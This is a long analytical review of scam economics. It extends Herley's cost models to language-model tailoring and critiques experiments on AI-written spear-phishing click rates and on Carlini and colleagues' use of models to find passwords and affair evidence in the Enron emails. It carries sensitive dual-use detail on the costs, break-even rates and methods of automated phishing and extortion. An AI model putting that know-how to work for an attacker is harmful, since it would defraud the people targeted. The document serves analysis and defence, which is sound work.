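A survey gives limited support for the filter. *It's All Over but the Crying* (Modic and Anderson, 2015) analysed answers from 6,609 people who had responded to a notice on a BBC website. Only 1% found advance-fee fraud plausible, the lowest share for any of the ten schemes in the survey. 146 people had replied to such an offer and 57 had lost something, or 39 losses per 100 replies. For phishing, which 4% found plausible, there were 917 replies and 202 losses, or 22 per 100. The higher rate of loss for the less plausible scheme is consistent with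 Herley's explanation that an implausible opening discourages people who would later back out.

Other schemes in the survey don't fit so well. Auction fraud looked more plausible than phishing, yet there were 80 losses for every 100 replies, perhaps because replying to a cheap auction often means buying the item. More people had replied to advance-fee offers than found them plausible, so the emails can't select only for gullibility. Modic and Anderson suggest that some people reply because they are too optimistic. The survey's participants chose to take part, were mostly graduates, and could count lost time or hope as a loss.

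Later scams relied less on absurdity. Park, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Scambaiter*, describe how Nigerian scams developed from simple untargeted emails into schemes aimed at users of classified advertising and dating sites. They studied fake payments to people selling things on Craigslist. Jakobsson (2015), in *How Vulnerable are We to Scams?*, found evidence that typical users considered recent scams, many of them targeted, substantially more credible than traditional ones. Replying directly to Herley, Jakobsson argued that targeting makes these scams believable to more people and increases their yield. In the messaging scams examined by *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), the largest categories that depended on a reply were romance messages and wrong-number messages, which are plausible because they look like texts meant for somebody else.

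Herley's formula can account for these scams too. Romance-baiting takes large sums from each victim, often using very cheap labour, so the ratio of C to G is low and the scam can stay profitable with more fruitless conversations. A Craigslist advertisement also identifies someone who expects a payment from a stranger, which makes them more likely to be viable even before the scammer contacts them. But because the formula can explain both absurd and believable openings, it is hard to test without measurements of C, G and d for each scam, which are rarely available.

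### Rivals, unequal gains and conversations that end early

Herley's 2012 model has one attacker, but real attackers compete for the same victims. He notes that rivals would reduce the number of viable targets. Rivals can also change how potential victims behave. In the theoretical model in *The Economics of Scams* (Miles and Pyne, 2017), clumsy scammers can protect the public, because a failed attempt warns people before they meet a more skilled scammer. Law enforcement that deters only the clumsy scammers can therefore increase the number of victims.

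Scammers also waste time on one another. *Victim as a Service* (2025) reports that Nigerian scammers use the codeword "alaye" early in a conversation to identify fellow fraudsters. This is weak evidence that fruitless conversations take enough time to be worth avoiding, and that competitors sometimes cooperate to avoid them.

The assumption that every viable target yields the same gain, G, conflicts with the 2010 model, which depends on some people being worth far more than others. An attacker who can see these differences should compare each person's expected gain with the cost of the attack, instead of ranking people only by how likely they are to pay. If an attack costs $40, a person who might yield $5,000 is worth attacking even with a 1 in 100 chance of paying, while one who might yield $360 needs at least a 1 in 9 chance. Together, the two models give a targeted attacker even more reason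 to leave people of ordinary means alone.

The model also treats the decision to attack as final, so every failure costs the full C. A real scammer can stop replying. In *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026), the scammer updates a belief about the other person after every exchange and can continue, probe further or leave. Stopping early lowers the cost of many failures, so a scammer can profitably start more conversations than Herley's formula would allow. The scammer's main danger is continuing too long with a decoy. Decoys lower the density of viable targets and may also get the scammer to reveal a money mule's account. Early stopping reduces C only for people who show their doubts quickly. Someone who chats happily for weeks and then refuses to pay still costs almost the full amount, unless language models make conversation cheap, as Carlini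 and colleagues expect them to do for tailoring.

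## What the models predict once tailoring costs cents

In both of Herley's models, most people escaped attack because attackers could not afford to target people who would pay nothing. Language models could cut the cost of an attack, C, to a small fraction of what it was. Herley did not calculate the effect of such a cut, so the results below come from a new calculation that puts a smaller C into his formula and keeps the rest of his main example unchanged.

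### Herley's example with C cut a hundredfold

In that example, one person in a hundred is viable, G is nine times C, and the attacker would score a viable target above another person 90% of the time. Suppose C falls to a hundredth of its old value, for contact and follow-up together. G is now 900 times C, and the slope at the most profitable point on the curve falls from 11 to:

**slope = (0.99 / 0.01) × (1 / 900) = 0.11**

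The slope determines the cutoff. If the scores of viable targets and of people who would not pay form two bell curves 1.81 standard deviations apart, the cutoff is 1.81/2 + ln(slope)/1.81 standard deviations above the average score of people who would not pay. At a slope of 11, the cutoff is 2.23 standard deviations above that average, and 34% of viable targets and 1.3% of people who would not pay score higher. At a slope of 0.11, the cutoff is 0.31 standard deviations below that average, and 98% of viable targets and 62% of people who would not pay score higher.

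In a population of 10,000, the attacker used to attack 34 viable targets and 129 other people, and now attacks 98 viable targets and about 6,160 others. The number of people attacked rises 38-fold, while the number of victims a little less than triples. Profit rises from about 180 to about 820 times the old C. The profit increase is slightly understated, because the people who pay also become cheaper to attack, which would raise G by 11%.

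Variety among victims also protects them much less than it did. When the viable targets are split into 20 kinds, the slope for each scam falls from about 220 to about 2.2, and the attacker goes after 68% of viable targets instead of 2%. Across the 20 scams, the attacker makes almost 18,000 approaches among 10,000 people, compared with about 12 before.

The change is even larger in Herley's extreme case, where everyone is vulnerable to one of 10,000 scams. About half of all people become victims instead of fewer than 1%, but each person receives around 360 approaches. People who heard from that many scammers would soon stop answering strangers. The formula doesn't account for this because it keeps the density of viable targets fixed no matter how many attacks people see.

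### What remains when failures cost nothing

As C approaches zero, so does the slope, and the attacker goes after everyone. The cost of failures drops out of the profit formula:

**N[dG − (1 − d)C] − F → NdG − F**

The attacker's profit then depends only on reach (N), density (d), the gain from each person who pays (G) and the fixed cost (F). In Herley's example, NdG is 900 times the old C, only 9% more than the attacker already earns after the hundredfold cut in C. Even cheaper models would add little, but a new way past spam filters, a more convincing story or a larger supply of money mules could add much more.

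Skill at choosing victims also loses most of its value. At the old cost, attacking all 10,000 people would have lost about 9,000 times C. At a hundredth of that cost, attacking everyone earns 97% as much as the best strategy. Attackers therefore no longer need to learn from hundreds of past victims before they can make money.

A small budget is also no longer much of an obstacle. Herley's attacker with $10,000 could easily run out of money at $20 an attempt. At 20 cents, the same budget pays for 50,000 attempts. If one person in 10,000 is a viable target, even an attacker who picked people at random would find five victims on average and have less than a 1% chance of finding none.

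Lohn (2026) makes a more hopeful prediction in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, which models attacks on computer systems with several layers of defence. If each of n defences fails independently with probability p, an attempt gets past all of them with probability pⁿ. Each extra layer multiplies that probability by p, so relatively few extra layers can offset a very large increase in attempts. In one of Lohn's examples, each defence fails 43% of the time, and ten of them keep the chance of any breach in five attempts to about 1 in 1,000. By the same formula, about 25 such defences would keep the chance that low against a million attempts.

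This model fits fraud poorly because the defences are not independent. A victim who trusts the scammer may retrieve the email from the spam folder, click past the browser's warning and assure the bank, when it asks, that the payment is genuine.

### How far C falls while people stay involved

The hundredfold cut is an assumption, and it requires a model to do almost all the work. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, full automation cuts the cost of phishing by more than 95%, or more than twentyfold. That figure covers finding targets, researching them, and writing, sending and improving emails, but not a long conversation with someone who replies. In the invented example of a researched campaign, automating just the first email cut C only by half.

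Human checking is another cost that may remain. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated what propagandists would save by having a model write their social media posts. Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations. A post written by a person cost 44 cents on average, and a model could write one for about a cent.

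Musser thought most propagandists would still want someone to read each post before publishing it. The saving then depends on how much faster people can review drafts than write posts, and on what share of the drafts is usable. If one draft in four is usable, a worker has to review four drafts for every post, so reviewing must be more than four times as fast as writing to save money. Musser assumed it was between two and ten times as fast, and found that a model became worthwhile, on average, once about 25% of its drafts were usable, with a plausible range of 12% to 51%. With 75% usable, the cost per post fell by about two thirds, which would save roughly $3 million on ten million posts.

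Full automation would cut the cost of a post more than fortyfold, while automation with human review would cut it about threefold. Cheaper tokens would barely lower the cost of a reviewed post, because nearly all of it is wages. More reliable models would lower it if propagandists trusted them enough to stop checking their output.

The next table applies cuts of different sizes to C in Herley's example, for a population of 10,000. It again gives profit as a multiple of the old C.

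| C falls to | Slope | Viable targets attacked | Others attacked | Profit (rounded) | Viable targets attacked, if split into 20 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 11 | 34% | 1.3% | 180 | 2% |
| One half (only the first email automated) | 5.5 | 49% | 3.2% | 280 | 4.5% |
| One third (a person reviews everything) | 3.7 | 58% | 5.2% | 350 | 7% |
| One twentieth | 0.55 | 89% | 28% | 660 | 34% |
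| One hundredth | 0.11 | 98% | 62% | 820 | 68% |
| Zero | 0 | 100% | 100% | 900 | 100% |

The attacker still has to be selective about targets as long as people do much of the work. Most of the change comes somewhere between a threefold and a twentyfold cut in cost.

A propagandist has less to automate than a scammer, because propaganda doesn't require a conversation with each reader. A scammer may have less need than a propagandist to review messages, because if a clumsy one loses a $70 victim, the scammer can move on to the next. But a scammer about to extract $100,000 has good reason to pay someone to check messages carefully, and can easily afford to.

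Musser also asked whether AI companies could push costs back up by detecting misuse and closing accounts. Replacing an account would take a worker an estimated half hour to two hours. If propagandists' only alternative were writing by hand, detecting about 4% of outputs would cancel the savings from a model whose drafts were usable 75% of the time. If they could also download a slightly worse model, with 70% of drafts usable, monitoring could add no more than about $740,000 to the cost of ten million posts, because beyond that they would switch to it. The same reasoning should apply to scammers, as long as a freely available model is good enough.

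### What a tailored email has to earn

Mass email has always depended on costs far below a few tenths of a cent per message. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) puts the cost of generating one email from a person's social media posts at 0.2 to 0.4 cents. Storm's untailored pharmacy campaign sent 348 million emails and brought in $2,732 worth of orders, less than a thousandth of a cent per email. At 0.3 cents each, the tailored text alone would have cost over $1 million, about 380 times the value of those orders.

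Tailoring therefore pays only if it raises the conversion rate or the gain per victim by enough. Leaving aside follow-up and fixed costs, a campaign breaks even when:

**conversion rate = cost per message / gain per payment**

| Cost per message | Break-even at a $100 gain | Break-even at a $1,000 gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 cents (writing only) | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 333,000 |
| 1.3 cents (with a cent for sending) | 1 in 7,700 | 1 in 77,000 |
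| 5 cents (Heiding and colleagues' tool, with sending) | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

Storm's pharmacy emails led to one order in 12.4 million. If a tailored email also brought in $100 per order, its success rate would have to be about 370 times higher to cover the cost of writing, and 1,600 times higher if sending each email cost another cent. If each success brought in $1,000, covering the writing alone would take a rate 37 times higher, or about one success in 333,000 emails. Storm's e-card emails already did better than that, but getting someone to open a free e-card is much easier than getting them to pay $1,000.

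A scam that already works fairly well needs a much smaller improvement. The invented generic campaign earned $400 from one recipient in 20,000, or two cents per email. Spending another 0.3 cents on each email would pay for itself if it raised the conversion rate by 15%, to about 1 in 17,400. The less a campaign earns per message, the larger the percentage improvement it needs from tailoring. Cheap tailoring is therefore most useful to scammers who take large sums, or whose messages already reach and persuade people, and least useful to spammers like those behind the pharmacy campaign.

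Building the tool also costs money, but an attacker can recover that cost from a moderately large group of targets. Heiding and colleagues compared their automated system, including its 260 hours of development, with human experts paid low foreign wages. For groups of around 5,000 people, such as a medium-sized company or a local community, the automated system was more profitable at every rate they used to convert clicks into money. Those rates came from legitimate marketing, so the comparison is better evidence about relative costs than about what either method would earn.

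A scammer can also avoid most of the expense by sending everyone the same crude email and using a model only on the people who reply. About 1,050 people reply in the generic campaign, so at 0.3 cents each, the model costs about $3.

### Whether scammers still need absurd stories

Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, expected AI to change scams most after the victim replied to the first email. They noted that the labor of talking people into sending money had limited scams. The far-fetched Nigerian email saved that labor by putting off anyone likely to back out. A scammer who could run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once from a laptop would have less reason to put anyone off. They also pointed out that more people would fall for a subtle and flexible scammer than for a story about a king with a billion dollars to give away.

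In the earlier invented example, the far-fetched emails made $10,500 and the believable ones lost $69,000 when each failed conversation cost $50. At 50 cents, the far-fetched emails make about $14,950 and the believable ones about $29,000. The two are equally profitable at about $8, so the cost would have to fall only slightly more than sixfold for the believable emails to become more profitable.

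This calculation assumes that a model persuades as many people as a human scammer would. Schneier and Raghavan expected models to do well because their tendency to make things up confidently, a drawback in most jobs, is useful in a scam. They did not test this with an experiment.

Their prediction is also hard to test. If scam emails have become more believable since 2023, language models are only one possible reason. Nigerian scammers had already moved to plausible stories aimed at online sellers by 2014, when people still did all the writing. Better evidence would be a scam whose opening changed once models began writing the replies, while its audience and labor supply stayed the same.

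### Attacks that are both broad and deep

So far, cheap tailoring has mostly meant a lower C. Attackers can also use it to raise G, by finding out what each victim would pay most for. Carlini and colleagues explore this for attackers who break into computers. Attackers who use ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until they pay, make much the same demand of everyone because customizing it for a million machines would take too much human work. A victim with good backups may refuse to pay for the files but might pay a great deal to keep a private message secret. Until recently, an attacker would have needed a person to read the victim's messages to find it.

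Carlini and colleagues use a simple formula, which they call a toy model:

**Value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of developing the attack**

This has the same form as NdG − F, the limit that Herley's formula approaches as failures become free. An attacker can increase the value by taking more from each victim, reaching more victims or developing the attack more cheaply. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to help with all three. In particular, cheaper development would make it worthwhile to attack previously ignored software with only a few thousand users.

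The formula has no term for people who are attacked but yield nothing. Carlini and colleagues argue that unreliable models are good enough for crime, since an attack that fails 10% of the time loses only 10% of its value. This is true if a failed attempt costs almost nothing, but a failure that uses up an account or alerts a bank costs the attacker more than the missed payment.

Researchers tested the idea on about half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The first task was to find passwords, credit card numbers and social security numbers. A conventional search tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its results were correct. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% were correct. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run on all the emails, while the cheapest suitable models cost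 $60 to $100. The researchers calculated that the model was worth the extra money if a stolen password sold for more than 40 cents, or a credit card number for more than $4.48.

The second task was closer to what a blackmailer would want. The researchers sorted the emails by employee and asked a model to describe everyone each employee wrote to. The model correctly inferred from hints spread across many messages that one man was having an affair with a coworker. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do this reliably, and running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee.

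At that price, a blackmailer would have to extort several thousand dollars with this one secret just to cover the search. Carlini and colleagues concluded that such attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable. They expected this to change soon, because the price of a given level of performance had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold in three years. If the price fell another hundredfold, the whole search would cost tens of dollars.

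The Enron test is good evidence of what the search costs, but it provides little evidence about income. The researchers did not blackmail anyone, so nobody knows how often a victim would pay. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the number of passwords, since people rarely email passwords now. The test also assumes the attacker already has the emails, and obtaining them may be the hardest part. A scammer who works only from public information would have far less material to use.

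### Cheap entry and the competition for victims

All these calculations concern a single attacker. If cheap tools let that attacker earn four times as much, other people will want to do the same.

Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, compared phishing to fishing in waters open to everyone. Phishers draw on a limited pool of money, which refills slowly because victims become more careful with what they have left. More phishing brings in more money at first, but past a certain point the total falls, just as too many boats leave too few fish to breed. No phisher can keep others out, so newcomers keep arriving until an hour of phishing pays no more than it costs, including what the phisher could have earned elsewhere.

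Suppose phishing pays $10 an hour when almost nobody does it, and the pay falls by $1 for every million hours phishers put in each year. If each hour costs a phisher $4, more people join until the total reaches six million hours and they are stealing $24 million. A new tool then cuts the cost to $1 an hour. The first to use it make a good profit, but others follow until the total reaches nine million hours. Each hour then brings in only $1, and the total stolen falls to $9 million.

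Herley and Florêncio drew the same conclusion from their model: easier phishing means less money stolen in total. They supported it with an estimate that phishing cost Americans about $61 million a year, a fiftieth of one widely reported figure. That would come to about $540 each if shared equally among the 113,000 participants another study had counted in an online market for stolen data. The estimate is rough. It uses a survey's median loss of $200 because Herley and Florêncio distrusted the mean of $886, which would have made the total more than four times as large.

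They also offered an explanation for why people keep phishing when it pays so poorly. Newcomers hear stories of easy money and hope to get lucky, while more experienced phishers may earn more by selling them tools and services than by phishing. Sellers of AI tools for fraud could profit in the same way, even if most of their customers did not.

Cheap entry could leave everyone else worse off even if phishers steal less money and each attacker earns less. In the example, phishers work 50% more hours after the new tool arrives, and automation can also let them produce many more messages per hour. Recipients have to spend time and attention on these messages. Herley and Florêncio considered the loss of trust in email and online commerce more serious than the stolen money.

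The prediction that total theft will fall also depends on how heavily attackers already compete. Herley and Florêncio assumed that phishing was already past its peak, which was reasonable when two thirds of the population had received phishing emails. Tailored attacks on ordinary people, by contrast, were rare because they cost so much. In the same example, if an hour of attacking costs $9, attackers put in only a million hours and steal $9 million. Cutting the cost to $5 raises the effort to five million hours and the total stolen to $25 million, the most this pool can yield. Only further cuts would reduce the total. Better tailoring might also enlarge the pool by reaching people whom crude messages never fooled.

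## Whether tailored phishing emails get more clicks

Several experiments have tested whether tailored emails persuade people whom a cruder message would not. Most measured clicks, and none measured payments.

### An automated tool against human experts

Heiding and colleagues tested their automated phishing tool on 101 people they had recruited through flyers and mailing lists around universities. They offered participants a $5 gift card or donation each and told them to expect targeted marketing emails, then randomly divided them into four groups.

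One group received an ordinary phishing email adapted from real spam. A second received an email written by human experts. The tool researched the people in the third group and wrote to them without human help. It did the same for the fourth group, but the researchers could correct its work before the emails went out.

| | Ordinary phishing | Human experts | Automated | Automated, with human help |
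|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who clicked | 3 of 26 | 13 of 24 | 14 of 26 | 14 of 25 |
| Click rate | 12% | 54% | 54% | 56% |
| 95% confidence interval | 4–29% | 35–72% | 35–71% | 37–73% |

The intervals, calculated from the number of clicks, show the true click rates that would fit each result. They are wide because each group had only about 25 people. The click rate for automated emails was 42 percentage points higher than for ordinary phishing. The true gap is probably between about 20 and 65 points, so luck is very unlikely to explain it. The automated and expert emails did equally well, but a true difference of up to 28 points in either direction would also fit the data.

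Of the profiles, 88% were accurate and useful, 8% covered the right person but contained little information, and 4% described somebody else. In the group with human help, the researchers changed the background research for 8% of the emails and the text of 48%. Three quarters of the text changes were minor, such as swapping a word. The click rate was hardly any higher than without human help.

All 101 participants were students or had other ties to a university, and all had just signed up to receive emails. Only 60 clicked or claimed their gift within a week, so some of the others may never have seen the message. The click rates would be higher among people who read it.

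### What the 12% and the 54% measure

Some of the 42-point gap probably reflects the ordinary email's worse offer and not its lack of tailoring. That email, addressed to "Dear Researcher", advertised an eight-week workshop costing $320, while the experts' email offered a research position and asked for no money. As printed, the ordinary email also gives February 2024 as the workshop's start date, although the sample emails for the other groups have deadlines in November 2024. If all the emails went out at about the same time, the workshop had ended months earlier.

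Emails without any individual tailoring can get click rates much higher than 12%. In the experiment in *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018), run before language models could write a convincing email, three such emails each went to 450 students. The click rate was 45% for one that used PayPal's name, 42% for one that used the name of the university's IT department, and 78% for one about a campus festival.

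The comparison with the experts is the most informative about tailoring. Their single email to the whole group and the tool's separate email to each person both got clicks from 54% of recipients. Heiding and colleagues therefore showed that a cheap tool can match experts, but found no sign that tailoring an email to each person gets more clicks than a good email tailored to the group.

Participants noticed the personalization, but it didn't lead more of them to click. About 40% of those who explained their reaction to an AI-written email said the personalization made them trust it, compared with about 20% for the experts' email and nobody for ordinary phishing. Heiding and colleagues reasonably doubt that a single email would work as well on a larger audience, but their experiment did not test this.

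A mistake makes the experts' result less certain. In 11 of their 24 emails, the link extended past the intended words to cover the remaining 25 words of the message. Eight of the 11 people who received these emails clicked, compared with five of the 13 who received a normal link. These numbers are too small to show that the mistake raised the click rate, but a larger link is easier to press. If the mistake did raise the rate, the experts' click rate without it would be closer to 38%, and individual tailoring might have had an advantage.

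The year before, language models had done worse than people. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) sent emails about Starbucks to 112 people recruited at and around a university. The click rate was 19–28% for an existing phishing email and 30–44% for one written by GPT-4. An email written by hand, following rules for making phishing credible and relevant, got 69–79%, and one that combined GPT-4 with those rules got 43–81%. Everyone in a group received the same email, so this study also tested group tailoring.

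Heiding and colleagues present the change between the two experiments as evidence that models had become better at deception. Better models probably helped, but the later tool also researched each person and used long instructions on persuasion, whereas the GPT-4 email in 2023 came from a one-sentence request. The offers and participants were different too, so the two experiments cannot show how much of the improvement came from the model.

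### Where "up to 50 times" more profit comes from

Heiding and colleagues also estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Their formula for hourly profit is:

**hourly profit = (click rate × share of clicks that pay × $136 − running cost) / hours per email − hourly wage**

The $136 is an industry estimate of what a successful attack brings in. The running cost covers sending the email and using the model, if there is one. The wage is what the attacker could earn in another job, set at either the American average of $34.55 or the Russian average of $5.47. The researchers used their three rates from legitimate marketing for the share of clicks that earn money.

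| | Ordinary phishing | Human experts | Automated | Automated, with human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per email | 15 | 30 | 1 | 4.4 |
| Running cost per email | 1 cent | 1 cent | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| **Hourly profit, American wage** | | | | |
| 0.6% of clicks pay | −$34.20 | −$33.70 | −$11.20 | −$24.60 |
| 2.35% of clicks pay | −$33.10 | −$31.10 | $65.70 | $7.40 |
| 7.9% of clicks pay | −$29.60 | −$22.90 | $309.60 | $108.80 |
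| **Hourly profit, Russian wage** | | | | |
| 0.6% of clicks pay | −$5.10 | −$4.60 | $17.90 | $4.50 |
| 2.35% of clicks pay | −$4.00 | −$2.00 | $94.80 | $36.50 |
| 7.9% of clicks pay | −$0.60 | $6.10 | $338.60 | $137.90 |

The closest match to "50 times" is in the bottom row, where the automated tool earns about 55 times as much per hour as the experts. The experts make a profit only in that row, so the other five have no meaningful ratio.

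In that row, each email brings in nearly the same amount, $5.79 for the tool and $5.82 for the experts, but the tool sends 60 emails an hour and the experts send two. After running costs, the tool brings in $344 an hour, about 30 times as much as the experts' $11.62. Subtracting the $5.47 wage from both removes almost half of the experts' income and hardly any of the tool's, which raises the ratio from 30 to 55.

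The result therefore depends mostly on the time per email. The one minute for the automated tool is an assumption, and at two minutes the advantage would be 27 times. The experts' half hour is harder to justify, because the calculation combines the click rate of an email tailored to a group with the time needed to tailor one to an individual. The half hour is close to the 34 minutes the researchers took to research one person and write to them by hand, but the experts' 54% click rate came from a single email sent to 24 people.

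If half an hour of work covered all 24 recipients, the experts would earn about $273 an hour, and the tool would be only 1.2 times as profitable. With a larger audience, the experts would spend even less time per recipient and would become more profitable than the tool, as long as the same email kept working.

The formula also leaves out the work that follows a click. Suppose each payment takes an hour of work to secure. The tool produces about 2.6 payments for every hour spent sending emails, so follow-up would take most of the attacker's day. The tool's advantage over the experts spending half an hour per email would fall from 55 times to about 17 times.

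Hourly profit matters most to an attacker with an unlimited supply of targets. For a fixed list of people, profit per recipient is more useful. In the same row, it is $5.64 for the tool and $3.07 for the experts, so the tool earns less than twice as much per recipient, before subtracting the $16,120 cost of building it.

The attacker recovers that cost only with a large enough audience. At Russian wages, the tool saves about $2.60 per email if the alternative is half an hour of an expert's time, so it becomes cheaper than the experts after about 6,200 emails. Heiding and colleagues put this figure at about 5,000. To make any profit, the attacker must send 2,859 emails if 7.9% of clicks lead to a payment, 10,213 if 2.35% do, and 54,123 if 0.6% do.

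The case for automation weakens as human labor gets cheaper. At American wages, the tool would become more economical than the experts after about 970 emails. At the $100 an hour assumed in the 2023 cost analysis, about 330 emails would be enough, but few people who write phishing emails for a living are likely to earn that much.

Later publications restate these results. In 2025 Microsoft reported a 54% click rate for AI-automated phishing and a possible fifty-fold increase in profit. Both numbers match those Heiding and colleagues had released the year before, so they almost certainly come from the same evidence. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the same experiment, with the same click rates and number of participants.

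### A test on 7,700 university employees

Individual tailoring did help in a much larger experiment. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Given only an email address, their system searched the web, summarised what it found about the person, chose a plausible sender and wrote a message.

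The system found public information linked to 4,010 of the addresses. The model wrote individually tailored emails to most of these people. A senior researcher wrote to another 100 by hand, with five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write. Everyone else received a generic email, either a password reset notice written by a person or a survey invitation written by a model.

Czybik and colleagues report that tailoring almost tripled the click rate, from about 4% to 10%. But most of the generic emails went to people with no public information, who seem to have been less likely to click on anything, possibly in part because of inactive accounts. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison.

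| Emails to people with public information | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individually tailored by a model | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Individually tailored by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a model | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Generic, written by a person | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |

Together, the two generic emails got clicks from 5.9% of this group. Automated tailoring therefore multiplied the click rate by about 1.8, an increase of 4.5 percentage points (likely range 2 to 7). Unlike the generic emails, the tailored ones were mostly about academic matters such as conferences and collaborations, so part of the gain may come from a more attractive subject.

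The handwritten emails had more than twice the click rate of the automated ones, although both used the same kind of information. Only 99 handwritten emails were delivered, so their true click rate could be anywhere from 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the automated emails' 10.4%. This result contradicts the smaller experiment, in which the tool and the experts tied. One likely reason is that Czybik and colleagues used small open models running on a single graphics card, to imitate an attacker who avoids commercial services. When they tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers, it produced better profiles.

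The university had warned its staff about the exercise and given them training material a week before the first emails, which probably made them more careful and lowered the click rates. The rates were also higher because the university had set its spam filter to let the messages through, which a real attacker could not arrange.

More information about a person did not make the automated emails more effective. Czybik and colleagues divided the recipients into three groups by the length of their profiles. The click rate was 12.7% for the shortest profiles, 12.1% for the middle group and 6.3% for the longest. People with long profiles do not seem to have been more cautious in general, since 10 of 183 clicked on a generic email, the same number as among those with short profiles. Compared with the generic email, tailoring more than doubled the click rate for people with the shortest profiles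 but barely raised it for those with the longest.

The researchers attribute this result to the model paraphrasing more when it had more material, which left fewer concrete details in the email. They measured only small differences in the text, and a stronger model might make better use of a long profile.

The whole automated process cost about $120 for 4,010 emails, or 3 cents each, so each click that tailoring gained over a generic email cost about 66 cents. Writing an email by hand takes seven minutes, which costs 64 cents at the Russian wage. Each click that the human writer gained over the model would therefore cost about $4.40, or $29 at the American wage.

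Whether that is worth paying depends on how many clicks make money. With the figures Heiding and colleagues borrowed, an average click brings in $3.20 if 2.35% of clicks make money and $10.74 if 7.9% do. At $3.20, a click covers the cost of automated tailoring but not the cost of an extra click gained through human work. Human work at Russian wages would also be worth paying for at $10.74.

### The story can matter more than the writer

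*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) measured whether people entered data after clicking. Researchers sent 684 people at an educational organisation AI-written emails that appeared to come from colleagues. Of the 87 who clicked, 35 entered data, or about two in five. That is far higher than the share of clicks that lead to a payment in the profit calculation, but it is much easier to get someone to fill in a form than to send money.

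The click rate depended heavily on the email's story. About 19% of recipients clicked when the email seemed to come from their supervisor, and 18% when it concerned something timely. Only one person in 216 clicked when it used a common phishing theme. A language model wrote all of these emails, and none needed research on the individual recipient.

In a 2025 test by Heiding and the news agency Reuters, about 11% of 108 older volunteers clicked on AI-written phishing emails. That rate is far below the 54% among university recruits, but the emails were different, so the gap doesn't show that older people are harder to fool. The test also had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI made any difference.

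### Which personal details help

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of personal detail in phishing emails. They asked 180 working adults in the United States for their employer, job title and responsibilities, and for a coworker's first name and a project the two shared. GPT-4o then wrote each participant eight phishing emails, at four levels of detail. The participants knew the emails were simulated phishing, and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

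| Information available to the model | Would open the link | Convincingness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Employer only | 31.9% | 56.6 |
| Also name and job title | 36.4% | 59.5 |
| Also job responsibilities | 36.3% | 60.7 |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 43.0% | 64.3 |

Only the most detailed emails clearly led more people to say they would click than the least detailed ones did. An email that mentioned only the employer, which an attacker could send to the whole staff, did about three quarters as well as the most detailed emails. Mentioning a coworker and a project accounted for most of the remaining gain, and these details are the hardest for an outsider to discover.

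Accurate personal details made the emails more convincing, but errors made them less so. In a third of their comments about personal details, participants gave the details as a reason for suspicion. One participant rejected an email that mentioned lesson plans because their job did not involve any. The participants had supplied all the information themselves, so a real attacker relying on web searches would probably make more of these mistakes.

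Among people who said they would not click, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, while the share who would just delete it rose from 14% to 20%. If people behave this way at work, security teams could also take longer to learn about tailored emails. But the survey asked about fictional emails, and people may act differently with a real inbox and a deadline.

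### Emails built from social media posts

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues collected posts from 200 public Instagram accounts and had five language models write 17,916 phishing emails based on them. Other language models then marked each email as passing or failing on eight qualities, such as persuasiveness and the credibility of the sender. They marked 92% of GPT-4's emails as personalized, compared with 8.6% of a sample of real phishing emails. Two people checked 150 of the AI-written emails and agreed with about 98% of the models' marks. This agreement makes the marks reliable as descriptions of the text, but it doesn't show that anyone would click.

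The researchers also asked 70 people to rate how suspicious a small selection of emails seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5. One group gave the AI-written emails an average of 2.75, while a separate group gave the real phishing emails 4.44. The first group also rated genuine office emails, which seemed slightly more suspicious than the AI-written ones, at 3.11.

But none of these people was reading an email written for them, so they could judge whether a message looked personal but not whether its details were true. The emails contained between 17 and 50 names of people, places, organisations and the like, most of them invented, and only one or two details came from the target's posts. The target might notice an invented friend or event that a stranger would miss, as Francia and colleagues' participants noticed tasks that were not part of their jobs.

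At the token prices Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues quote, an average GPT-4 email in their data would cost about 1.2 cents, more than the 0.2 to 0.4 cents they report. Such an email used 553 input tokens, at $10 per million, and 208 output tokens, at $30 per million. A campaign that earned $100 per payment would then need one payment in 8,300 emails to cover the cost of writing them, instead of one in 33,000 at 0.3 cents each. A cheaper model could lower the cost, although in their tests the alternatives to GPT-4 produced usable emails less often.

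The 1.2-cent figure excludes the cost of collecting the posts. The 3 cents in Czybik and colleagues' experiment and the 4 cents in Heiding and colleagues' both cover researching each person as well as writing the email. In the German experiment, about two thirds of the money went to finding and summarising information.

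## How much knowing the person adds to persuasion

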